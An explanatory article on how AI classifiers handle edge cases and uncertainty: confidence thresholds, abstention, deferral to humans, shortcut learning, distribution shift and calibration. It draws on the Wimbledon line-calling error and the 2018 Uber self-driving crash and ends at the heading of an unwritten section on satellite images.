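# Handling edge cases and uncertainty in AI classifiers: thresholds, human review and fallback

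## Classifiers, confidence and the choice not to decide

A classifier assigns an input to one of a set of categories. Spam filters sort mail, hospital software sorts scans, and a driverless car sorts the objects around it into pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and so on. Classifiers are useful because they return an answer every time, quickly and without supervision, but this also makes them risky when an input is rare, new, ambiguous or outside what the designers assumed. Engineers call such inputs edge cases. Most tests contain few of them, so ordinary accuracy figures show little about how well a classifier handles them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on this problem to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer.

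### The point on Court No. 1

On 8 July 2025 Taylor Fritz played Karen Khachanov in a Wimbledon quarter-final. The tournament had replaced its line judges that year with Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball and announces aloud when it lands out. Fritz led by two sets to one and was serving at 15–0 in the opening game of the fourth set. The BBC's *Point replayed in Fritz match after line call 'malfunction'* (2025) reports that his first serve landed out and a ball child went to collect the ball from the middle of the court. Fritz began his next service motion while the child was still crossing the net, and the All England Club later said this was why the system did not recognise the start of the point. Replays show the child back in position by the time Fritz struck the ball, according to Church's *Wimbledon explains latest electronic line call blunder amid ongoing controversy*,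 and the players carried on as normal.

During the rally Fritz hit a forehand that landed well inside the baseline, and the loudspeakers announced "fault". The wording revealed the error, because only a serve can be a fault, while a long rally shot is "out", as the AFP account in Channels TV's *Wimbledon Line Technology Fails Again As Fritz Reaches Semis* (2025) notes. The club confirmed that the system had tracked the forehand as if it were a serve. A serve has to land in the service box, which ends 6.4 metres from the net, but a rally shot may land anywhere up to the baseline, at 11.9 metres. A good deep forehand lands beyond the service box, so the system may have measured the bounce perfectly and still called a fault because it treated the shot as a serve.

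The chair umpire, Louise Azemar-Engzell, called "stop", phoned to find out what had happened, and ordered a replay because of a "malfunction". According to the Associated Press report *Wimbledon's electronic line-calling system malfunctions in quarterfinal*, Khachanov won the replayed point and Fritz won the match. Fritz thought he had probably lost the original point anyway, and the replay gave him a first serve instead of a second.

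The Lawn Tennis Association, which governs the sport in Britain, had already warned umpires about the start of a point in *Working with Electronic Line Calling* (2024). The live system relies on an operator to start tracking before every serve and select the correct service box, and a quick underarm serve can catch the operator off guard. The club did not say whether an operator or the software missed the start of Fritz's point.

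People also disagree about whether this was a failure of AI. The day before, the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, told reporters, "So it is not AI", when asked about a different match in which someone had switched the tracking off. Fendrich (2025), in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*, quotes her describing cameras that call the lines automatically and people who keep the system running. A few days earlier, Crowley (2025) had reported for Reuters that the same system used AI to analyse footage. The label matters little here. Hawk-Eye turns camera images into one of a few fixed answers, none of which meant "something about this point is wrong", and a neural network limited to the same answers would have had the same problem.

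### From scores to a category

Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, define a classifier as a function from inputs to a finite set of classes. A probabilistic classifier returns a number for every class, and the program then takes the class with the highest one. Suppose a shop sorts customers' messages into billing, delivery and returns. The model reads a message and produces three raw scores: 2.0 for billing, 1.0 for delivery and 0.1 for returns. A standard formula called softmax turns raw scores $s_i$ into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1:

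$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The shares here are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The program files the message under billing, with 0.66 as its confidence score. If the program is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, about two in three answers with that score will be right.

Developers train the model on messages that people have already labelled (the training data), adjusting its internal numbers until the right category tends to score highest. They hold back other labelled messages (the test data) and count how many the model gets right. The resulting accuracy figure applies to messages like those in the test data.

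Hawk-Eye does well in tests designed for line-calling systems. The International Tennis Federation's list of *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems* puts it in the top "Gold" class, which includes live calls on grass. The current test rules are set out in the ELC Authorisation Body's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026). For the accuracy test, a ball cannon typically stands three to five metres from the target and fires at least ten balls at each of five or more places on the court, all landing within 100 millimetres of the outer edge of a line. High-speed video gives the true landing point to the nearest millimetre. Later stages add real matches, which can include events missing from the cannon test, such as a ball child crossing the net as a player starts to serve, but the rules state that it "is not possible to test every scenario".

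A single accuracy figure also mixes two kinds of mistake. For a yes-or-no question, a false positive is a wrong "yes" and a false negative is a wrong "no". If the question is whether a serve is a fault, the call against Fritz was a false positive, and failing to call a serve that lands long would be a false negative. If 100 of 1,000 serves are faults, a system that catches 95 of them and wrongly calls 9 good serves makes 14 mistakes, for an accuracy of 98.6%. A broken system that never calls a fault makes 100 mistakes, all false negatives, and is still 90% accurate. Which kind of mistake matters more depends on the use. A spam filter does more harm by throwing away a job offer than by letting an advertisement through.

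Suppose the shop now receives the message "Your van knocked down my fence", a claim for damage that fits none of the three categories. The model still produces scores, perhaps 0.3, 1.5 and 0.2, which softmax turns into 0.19, 0.64 and 0.17. The message goes to delivery with almost the same confidence as the billing message had, because the shares must add up to 1 across the listed categories and "none of these" is not on the list. Softmax also uses only the differences between scores. If all three scores had been lower by 7, as might happen with a message that resembles nothing in the training data, the shares would have been the same. A message that fits every category badly can therefore get the same shares as one that fits a single category well.

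The obvious fix is to add a category called "Other", but a model may fail to choose it when it should. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Fallback*, tested this with four models built to choose from lists of options. Each model received a text, fifteen ordinary options and one option named Other. In one version of the task, the right category was among the fifteen; in the other, the researchers had replaced it, so Other was the right answer. One model, Intern-Decision, had correctly classified 329 questions from a standard set when it could see every category. On those same questions, it was right 97.9% of the time when the right category was among the options and 23.1% of the time when it should have chosen Other.

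Wording accounts for part of that drop. The 23.1% came from instructions that defined Other as whatever the fifteen options did not cover. On the full set of 500 questions, listing the members of Other in the instructions raised the model's rate of correct "Other" answers from 22.6% to 59.4%. Not every model fails this way. Another model, Kev, stayed at 74% or above on all three question sets under both wordings. Having Intern-Decision name the category first, and letting a fixed rule decide whether that category counted as Other, also helped. The share of questions it got right in both versions rose from 21.0%, under the exclusion wording, to 65.8%. But this remedy needs a complete list of categories, and unforeseen inputs cannot be listed in advance. The experiment did not test such inputs, because the models had a definition for everything in Other.

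### Declining, passing on and falling back

Alternatively, the system can abstain, which means declining to give an answer, whatever happens to the case next. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the usual construction, in which a second function compares the classifier's confidence score with a threshold and releases the answer only if the score is higher. With a threshold of 0.8, the shop's program would have withheld its answers on both the fence and the billing message, avoiding one mistake but also losing one correct answer. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) instead uses training examples labelled "TBD", for insufficient evidence, alongside "yes" and "no", so that the model can learn to recognise when there is too little evidence. This approach can still be combined with a threshold.

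Deferral means passing the case to a particular other decision-maker, either a person or another model. A fallback is the action a system is designed to take when it can't produce a reliable answer in time. Usage in the literature is looser. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) has a low-confidence system "fall back to a safe default", with popularity ranking and manual review as examples. Popularity ranking is a fallback in the strict sense, but manual review is a deferral because a person has to decide.

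The tennis point shows how much the three differ in practice. Had Hawk-Eye abstained, it would have made no call on Fritz's forehand, which would have done no harm because the ball was good. But a live line-calling system announces only outs and faults, so players take silence to mean "in". To abstain properly, it would need a separate signal for "no call"; otherwise every abstention would count as a call in favour of whoever hit the ball. Deferral would have left the call to the chair umpire, who had watched the rally and knew that the shot was not a serve. A fallback would have been a standing rule, for instance that the players stop and replay the point whenever the system has missed its start.

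Wimbledon did end up with a replay, but a person had to notice the error because Hawk-Eye had issued the wrong call just as it would any other. In March 2026 the organisers announced video reviews for some of the umpire's own judgement calls, such as whether a ball bounced twice. Reuters reported in *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026) that players still could not challenge the electronic line calls.

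### Ambiguous cases and new ones

Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons for a classifier to decline. The first, ambiguity rejection, applies when the model cannot recover the correct relation between input and category. The categories may overlap, or the input may lack the fact that would settle the matter. For example, "Where is my money?" could be about a bill or a return. The model may also be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curved border. More training data of the same kind fixes none of these problems. Ruggieri and Pugnana use "ambiguity" only for the inherent randomness of the cases. They treat an unsuitable model as a separate problem, which a system can address by choosing among several models.

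Novelty rejection applies when an input is too unlike anything in the training data. The survey lists several causes: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, the world changes after training, and some people construct inputs to mislead the classifier. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that makes no prediction for patients younger than those it was trained on. More data would help here, if someone can obtain it.

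The two kinds of case can produce very different scores. An ambiguous input lies near the border between categories and tends to produce close scores, such as 0.51 against 0.49. A new input can lie far from both the training examples and the border, where the model returns a high score for one category. A ball that might have touched the outer edge of the line is ambiguous. Fritz's point was new because of the order of events before the forehand. The forehand itself was ordinary, so a check on the ball's flight alone would probably have found nothing odd.

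Before relying on an option to decline, designers need to know, among other things, whether the system can detect when it may be wrong. Doku proves that raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy only if the system is at least as accurate, on average, on cases above any cut-off as on those in any band just below it. Real confidence scores can fail this condition. On film ratings split by date, a score based on how much data the system had seen broke the pattern of steady improvement as often as declining at random did.

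Passing a case on helps only if the person or model that receives it is more likely to be right than the classifier, perhaps because they have information it lacks, as the umpire did. Human experts also cost money and can review only a limited number of cases.

Developers often report how many cases their system declines or hands over. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, objects that such a rate "says nothing about what happens to deferred cases". Somebody may decide them well, badly or too late. The players on Court No. 1 could wait while the umpire telephoned, but a car in moving traffic can't wait for a decision.

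## Why unusual cases are misclassified

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, and tracked her until the car hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her at each moment.

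| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
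| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software could also have labelled her a pedestrian, but it never did. The labels mattered because the software used them to predict where an object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. Each change of label also erased the record of her earlier positions, which might have shown that she was moving across the road. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no expected destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only by tracking their movement while continuously labelling them as pedestrians.

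When the software did recognise the danger, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB said the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a television show on her phone, and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and operator training covered such crossings. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

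### Five kinds of edge case

A person pushing a bicycle is a rare type of pedestrian. A model learns about pedestrians mostly from examples of people walking without bicycles, so it may misclassify this person as a cyclist. Training it on more examples of people pushing bicycles might fix that.

Some inputs belong to no known category, like the shop customer's complaint about a damaged fence. A label for unknown inputs is useful only if the rest of the system handles them well. Uber's software had such a label, "other", but it helped little because the software then treated everything under it as stationary.

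An ambiguous input has more than one defensible answer. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of language models on medical questions, found 107 questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. In one, every model chose to assess the patient and summon help, while the answer key said to check the pulse. Two of that question's answer options were also missing part of their text. The study recommends reviewing such questions but does not call them confirmed errors, because no clinician had independently judged them. Still, the key may well be wrong when all twelve models agree on a different answer.

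Another of the 107 questions refers to a figure that is not in the dataset, and knowing more medicine would not supply the missing evidence. A dirty camera lens or a bad phone line also degrades the evidence. The classifier still answers in these cases because it calculates a result from whatever input it receives.

Finally, a system can detect something correctly but interpret it in the wrong context, as Hawk-Eye may have done with Fritz's forehand. The meaning of the bounce depended on what had happened several seconds earlier, so training on more bounces wouldn't have helped.

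These kinds can overlap. The woman in Tempe was a rare type of pedestrian, the software kept discarding evidence about her movement, and it interpreted her position using a rule about where people cross. Fixing only one of those problems might not have prevented her death.

### Why training neglects rare cases

Developers usually train a classifier by adjusting it to reduce its average error over the training data. If the data contain several groups of cases, the average is

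$$L = \sum_g \pi_g L_g$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of the data in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average error on that group. (The error here is usually a smoother penalty than a plain count of mistakes, but the averaging works the same way.) Suppose a rare group makes up 1% of the data. A change that reduces the error on everything else by 0.2 percentage points lowers the average by 0.198 points. The same change could raise the error on the rare group by 19 points, adding 0.19 to the average, and training would still count it as an improvement.

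A large model can often avoid this trade-off by fitting the rare examples too. But a handful of examples may be little help in predicting what the next rare case will look like.

A group's rarity does not reliably explain why a classifier does badly on it, and more data may not fix the problem. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied how much of the training data came from each group in four image and text datasets, and concluded that the existing explanations, including rarity, are unreliable. A model can even do better on the rarer group. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. These can be taken with the beam passing from back to front or from front to back, and the front-to-back view magnifies the heart. The test set had 2,960 back-to-front images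 and 16,032 front-to-back ones, yet the model found 59% of the enlarged hearts in the rarer view, where the images were easier to read, and 46% in the common one.

### Shortcuts

Rare cases are more likely to be misclassified when the common cases share an easily learned feature that the rare ones lack. Suppose that 95% of the waterbirds in a set of training photographs are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A model that uses only the background will be right 95% of the time without learning anything about birds. But it will misclassify every duck photographed in a wood, so it will do worse on those photographs than if it guessed at random.

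*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), drawing on a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, describes shortcut learning as reliance on superficial patterns or misleading correlations in the training data. One of its tests gives every category of picture its own colour tint, so that a model can learn the tints and ignore the objects. Another places birds against conflicting backgrounds. Ordinary test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so a shortcut that works on the training data tends to work on the test data too, which raises the test score.

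Imbalanced training data makes a classifier more likely to rely on shortcuts. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that when unequal group sizes create a misleading correlation and training minimises average error, a stronger correlation can widen the gap in error between groups.

Newer, more general models also take shortcuts. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about pictures. In three sets of pictures, an object had been painted out but its usual surroundings remained, and the model still reported the object in 56% to 65% of cases. Additional training designed to remove the association between objects and their surroundings reduced this to between 12% and 23%. The paper also notes that a model that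 ignores context can lose some correct answers, because context sometimes helps a model recognise an object that is there.

*PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish captions that are deliberately at odds with a picture from captions that simply don't belong to it. This should be impossible without seeing the picture, yet all but one of the models did better with the text alone than with the picture included. Something in the wording or style of the captions evidently gave away the answers.

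A robot's control program can learn to choose a task from the camera view instead of following the task it is given. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested this in simulation by pairing certain tasks with certain views during training and then changing the pairings. One version of the program never completed its assigned task. It scored 0.65 on a measure of how far it instead carried out the tasks paired with that view in training. The paper's improved version scored 0.05 and completed 58% of its assigned tasks.

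### Where the training data run out

A classifier also has to label inputs that fall outside the range of its training data. Suppose a program separates pedestrians from cyclists by speed alone, and its training examples range from 0 to 10 metres per second. It might learn to label anything faster than 3 metres per second a cyclist, including an object moving at 30 metres per second. Nobody chose that label for such fast objects, and there were no training examples near that speed to confirm or correct it.

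Real models use thousands or millions of numbers instead of one, and their boundaries can bend in complicated ways, but they still assign every possible input to a class, however far it is from the training data.

### What a test score hides

Suppose 99% of a system's cases are ordinary, and it gets 99.5% of those right but only 40% of the unusual ones. In 100,000 cases, it will make 495 mistakes on the 99,000 ordinary ones and 600 on the 1,000 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is about 98.9%, even though 55% of its errors come from 1% of its cases. If it got every unusual case wrong, its accuracy would still be 98.5%.

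Poor accuracy on unusual cases is harder to detect with a small test. A test of 1,000 cases would contain about ten unusual ones, so 40% and 80% accuracy on them would differ by only four correct answers. If the developers removed unusual cases while cleaning the data, the test would show 99.5% accuracy because only ordinary cases would remain.

The accuracy score can also go out of date. If unusual cases rise from 1% to 5% of the work, accuracy falls to about 96.5% and errors more than triple, even though the system has not changed. The fall equals the increase in the share of unusual cases multiplied by the gap between the error rates for unusual and ordinary cases. Here, that is 4 percentage points times 59.5 points, or about 2.4 points. A shift towards easier cases would raise the score.

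This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained and tested on and the cases it receives in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides such shifts into three types. In the shop, a flood of returns after Christmas would be a label shift, because the categories change in frequency while the messages within each one look the same. If customers began writing in a different style, that would be a covariate shift, because the inputs would change but the right answers would not. If the shop decided that its delivery team should now handle damaged goods, that would be a concept shift, because the same message would have a new right answer.

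To remedy this, developers can break the score down by group, but they have to know which groups to look for. In the X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, the model was 87% accurate on 22,281 test images. It found only 47% of the enlarged hearts and correctly cleared 94% of the other images. These figures imply that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that never reported one would have been about 85% accurate.

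The researchers first grouped the images by recorded facts such as sex, age, race and image type, and accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across the groups. They then had an algorithm sort the images into 15 groups by their visual features and the model's predictions, without using those recorded facts. Accuracy across these groups ranged from 61% to 92%. One group, associated with men with a high body mass index, had an accuracy of 89%, slightly above the overall accuracy. But the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group, plus or minus ten percentage points. Few patients in the group had the condition, so missing nearly all of them barely lowered the group's accuracy.

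Some of the spread comes from the method. The algorithm used the model's own predictions, so it could group images partly because the model had classified them the same way. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model had classified almost every image as positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly classified only 2% of the other images as negative. Any collection of positive predictions would have much the same pattern. A doctor can still see from the group that many of those predictions were wrong, but the group may not correspond to any particular kind of patient.

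Differences between other groups remain unexplained. In two groups with similar recorded characteristics, the shares of enlarged hearts the classifier found differed by 24 percentage points, although the higher figure is uncertain by 18 points either way. The dataset records more than 80 facts about patients and images, far more than most datasets, but the cause of this difference may not be among them.

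### Right once, wrong the next time

So far, each case has had a single result, right or wrong, but general-purpose language models, which can also work as classifiers, may answer the same question differently on different tries. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

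The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family. Repetition alone explains some of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right only 88.5% of the time. Given several chances, these five models could solve every family, so they mostly had the ability but didn't use it reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all the models, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

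These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The results do show that today's best models still have edge cases, even on tasks a child could do.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, found that its first eight models all missed the same 461 of its 2,876 items (16%) in all three runs. Repeating the question or switching to another of the eight would not have helped on those items. Progress was also uneven. Accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% even as overall scores rose, and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour. A developer who switches to a better model may therefore fix some edge cases but introduce others.

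### What staged and live tests cover

Tennis officials test line-calling systems more realistically than most developers test classifiers. Under the 2026 rules of the ELC Authorisation Body, a Gold-level system that makes live calls must first get every call right in a ball-cannon test, with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. It must then pass a choreographed session, in which players act out specified situations, followed by two or three days of matches. Next, it runs silently for three or four days of a real tournament. Finally, it makes the calls at another tournament, with line umpires standing by.

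The choreographed session is the natural place to stage an odd sequence like the start of Fritz's point, but somebody has to think of it first. Real matches can include sequences nobody thought of, but they may be too short to include rare ones. The rules allow a Gold-level live system one missed or incorrect call per 12 hours, measured over at least 120 hours of operation. A sequence that confuses the system once every 1,000 hours on average has an 89% chance of not occurring in 120 hours.

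A system that has passed all these stages on hard courts needs only one further accuracy test to qualify for grass, but it needs more matches and live tournaments to qualify for clay.

Errors of context can also go unnoticed. If a system mistakes a rally shot for a serve, its decision changes only when the ball lands somewhere that is good in a rally and bad for a serve, as Fritz's forehand did. A ball that lands in the correct service box is good either way, and one that lands beyond the baseline is bad either way. For their reliability audits, the officials check video of the match and a file that typically gives the time and place of each bounce and the system's decision. That file could show no errors even if the system had lost track of the point.

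Systems differ in what signals an upcoming serve. The Lawn Tennis Association's guidance describes an operator who starts the tracking, whereas the ITF's *Player Analysis Technology Approval Report* (2025) on Rigour Tennis ELC Live states that the system's software identifies serves automatically. The approval covers compliance with the rules of tennis and does not establish whether the system's calls are accurate.

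Live calling is now spreading to smaller events, with looser error limits. The ITF's *PlayReplay Electronic Line Calling system gets real-time silver status* (2026) announced the first live system to qualify at Silver level, the level for second-tier international tournaments. Silver systems are allowed to miss or get wrong one call every six hours, twice the Gold rate.

After a system qualifies, officials can keep a log of its faults at each tournament. The log includes errors of context. Selecting the wrong service box counts for 10 points if play stops and 2.5 if it continues, and a clearly wrong "fault" or "out" call counts for 10. A Gold-level system is allowed an average of two points per match over the tournament, so if it covers 64 matches, it could make twelve calls like the one against Fritz and still be within the limit.

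## What a confidence score measures and when it misleads

Before a program acts on a classifier's answer, it needs some indication of whether the answer is likely to be wrong. For most classifiers, the only indication is the confidence score. How useful the score is depends partly on why the answer might be wrong.

### Uncertainty in the case and in the model

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare tossing a coin with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could look the word up in a dictionary (it means head), while no amount of study would reveal how the coin will land. Researchers use "aleatoric" for uncertainty that comes from the case itself and "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned.

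Suppose a car's camera reads speed-limit signs, and one photograph is so blurred that the first digit could be a 3 or an 8. If blurred 30s and blurred 80s produce the same pixels, more photographs like it would only confirm how often each answer is right. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and the best possible score may be close to 0.5 for each sign. Now suppose the camera takes a sharp picture of a round clock above a shop. Any person would recognise it, but the training data contained no clocks. This uncertainty is epistemic, and the developers could remove it by adding pictures of clocks and a category for them.

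The labels depend on what the designers treat as fixed. For example, a second, closer photograph would resolve the uncertainty about the blurred sign. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example, in which two classes overlap on one measurement but separate once the model receives a second. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that a richer model can sometimes learn what a simpler one treats as noise.

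The blurred sign can also involve both kinds at once. If all the training photographs were sharp, the model never learned that blurred 30s and 80s look alike, and it may read the sign as 30 with a confidence of 0.95 even though the picture doesn't show which number it is.

### Separating the two in practice

One common method trains several models on the same task, known as an ensemble, and compares their probabilities. It splits the total uncertainty like this:

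$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{D}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

$H$ is entropy, which is 0 when one category has all the probability and 1 bit when two categories have half each. $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $M$ members' probabilities, and $D$, the remainder, measures how far the members disagree. If two members both give the blurred sign 50% for 30 and 50% for 80, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one member is certain of 30 and the other is certain of 80, the average is still 50–50 and the total is 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

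Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use a case like the second to show that researchers' definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. If it means disagreement among the plausible models, it is as high as it can be. If it means the number of models that still fit the data, it is almost as low as it can be, because only two remain. If it means distance from the training data, the example doesn't give enough information to determine it.

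The formula also does poorly in experiments. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the pictures similarly, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in the collection, but the researchers estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

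Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. The benchmark results are more encouraging, because two measures built separately, a distance from the training data and an ordinary confidence score, had a correlation of only 0.15. However, the distance measure had an advantage because its developers had tuned it on the same kind and strength of image corruption as the test used, and its lead disappeared when the corruption became stronger.

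Designers often don't need the split and can instead ask what would settle the case. When a customer writes "Where is my money?" to the shop, a follow-up question to the customer would settle it.

### What softmax leaves out

Most classifiers don't attempt a split and report only the largest softmax share. This number measures relative support among known categories, not whether the input is familiar, so the shop's fence complaint scored almost as high as a real billing question (0.64 against 0.66).

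Further from the training data, the score can rise instead of falling. With two categories, softmax depends only on the gap $d$ between the two raw scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose the program that separates pedestrians from cyclists at 3 metres per second calculates the gap in favour of "cyclist" as the speed minus 3. It labels an object moving at 4 metres per second a cyclist with a confidence of 0.73. At 10 metres per second, the fastest speed in its training data, the confidence is 0.999. At 30 metres per second, where the object is almost certainly a car, its confidence in "cyclist" is above 0.99999999999.

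Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of neural network generally becomes highly confident on inputs far from its training data. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw scores change linearly with the input. The outermost regions extend forever, so moving outwards in almost any direction widens the gap between the top score and the rest without limit, and the confidence approaches 1. The proof requires only a mild condition that ordinary trained networks almost certainly meet.

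The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an input can move outwards. But high scores on wrong answers occur there too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two ImageNet pictures that a network misclassified as a typewriter keyboard and a stone wall, with confidences of 83% and 88%. Hein and colleagues also show that another type of network avoids the problem. Its scores depend on the distance to stored examples, and it gives nearly equal scores to all categories when an input is far from every example.

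### Calibration

A calibrated score matches the frequency of right answers. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a model with perfect calibration satisfies

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

for every $p$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. To check this on real data, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

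| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.07$$

A value of 0 would be perfect. This model is overconfident in every bin, by 7 percentage points on average.

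Guo and colleagues found that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On a standard set of images, a small network of a 1998 design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was right more often but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. The penalty used in training is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the share given to the right category, so the penalty is 0.105 for a share of 0.9 and 0.010 for a share of 0.99. Once a large network gets nearly every training example right, it can still lower the penalty by raising its confidence. The researchers' explanation, which they did not claim to have proved, is that this higher confidence carries over to new cases, where the network is sometimes wrong.

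That finding is now out of date, and newer classifiers can be well calibrated on familiar data. The sixteen classifiers in the satellite study below had calibration errors between 0.020 and 0.064 on clean images.

However, calibration is only an average. Suppose the shop's program gives 100 messages a confidence of 0.9, and it classifies all 90 ordinary messages correctly and all 10 strange ones incorrectly. Its calibration error on these messages is zero, even though 0.9 is far too high for the strange ones.

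### Calibration and ranking

A system can use confidence scores to hold back errors and release correct answers only if the errors have lower scores. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A program that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the errors. Another program, equally accurate, might give every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. It would be overconfident by about 19 points, but any cut-off between 0.98 and 0.99 would separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

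Researchers often measure how well confidence scores rank answers by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested on familiar ImageNet pictures came within 0.014 of a plain softmax score on this measure. Two methods ranked answers considerably better but were less accurate, so they lost their advantage when the researchers measured accuracy with some answers withheld.

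### Three ways to get a better score

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, $T$, before applying softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest penalty on labelled examples kept back from training. With $T = 2$, the billing message's confidence falls from 0.66 to 0.50. The category with the highest score stays the same, so the method can't reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective at correcting overconfidence on data similar to that used to choose $T$. But the same $T$ applies to every input, familiar or not. The fence message falls from 0.64 to 0.48, still just behind the billing message. For the networks in Hein and colleagues' theorem, no fixed temperature stops confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data.

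An ensemble's confidence is usually the average of its members' probabilities. If one member gives the fence message 0.9 for delivery and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, so disagreement lowers the score. This helps catch errors only if the members make different mistakes. Models trained on the same data may all have learned the same shortcut, and then they will agree on the wrong answer.

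A developer can also prompt a language model to give its confidence in words or numbers or, if the service reveals them, read the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, such as the letters A to E. The confidence numbers a model writes tend to be coarse. In the video study described below, they clustered on a few values such as 0.7 and 0.9, so raising the cut-off from 0.71 to 0.83 lowered the share of questions answered only from 63.7% to 63.0%.

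All three can look good when tested on familiar data. Ovadia and colleagues ran a large comparison on changed data in 2019, which later papers still cite as the standard result. They found that temperature scaling often failed under even moderate shifts, while ensembles kept their calibration better.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

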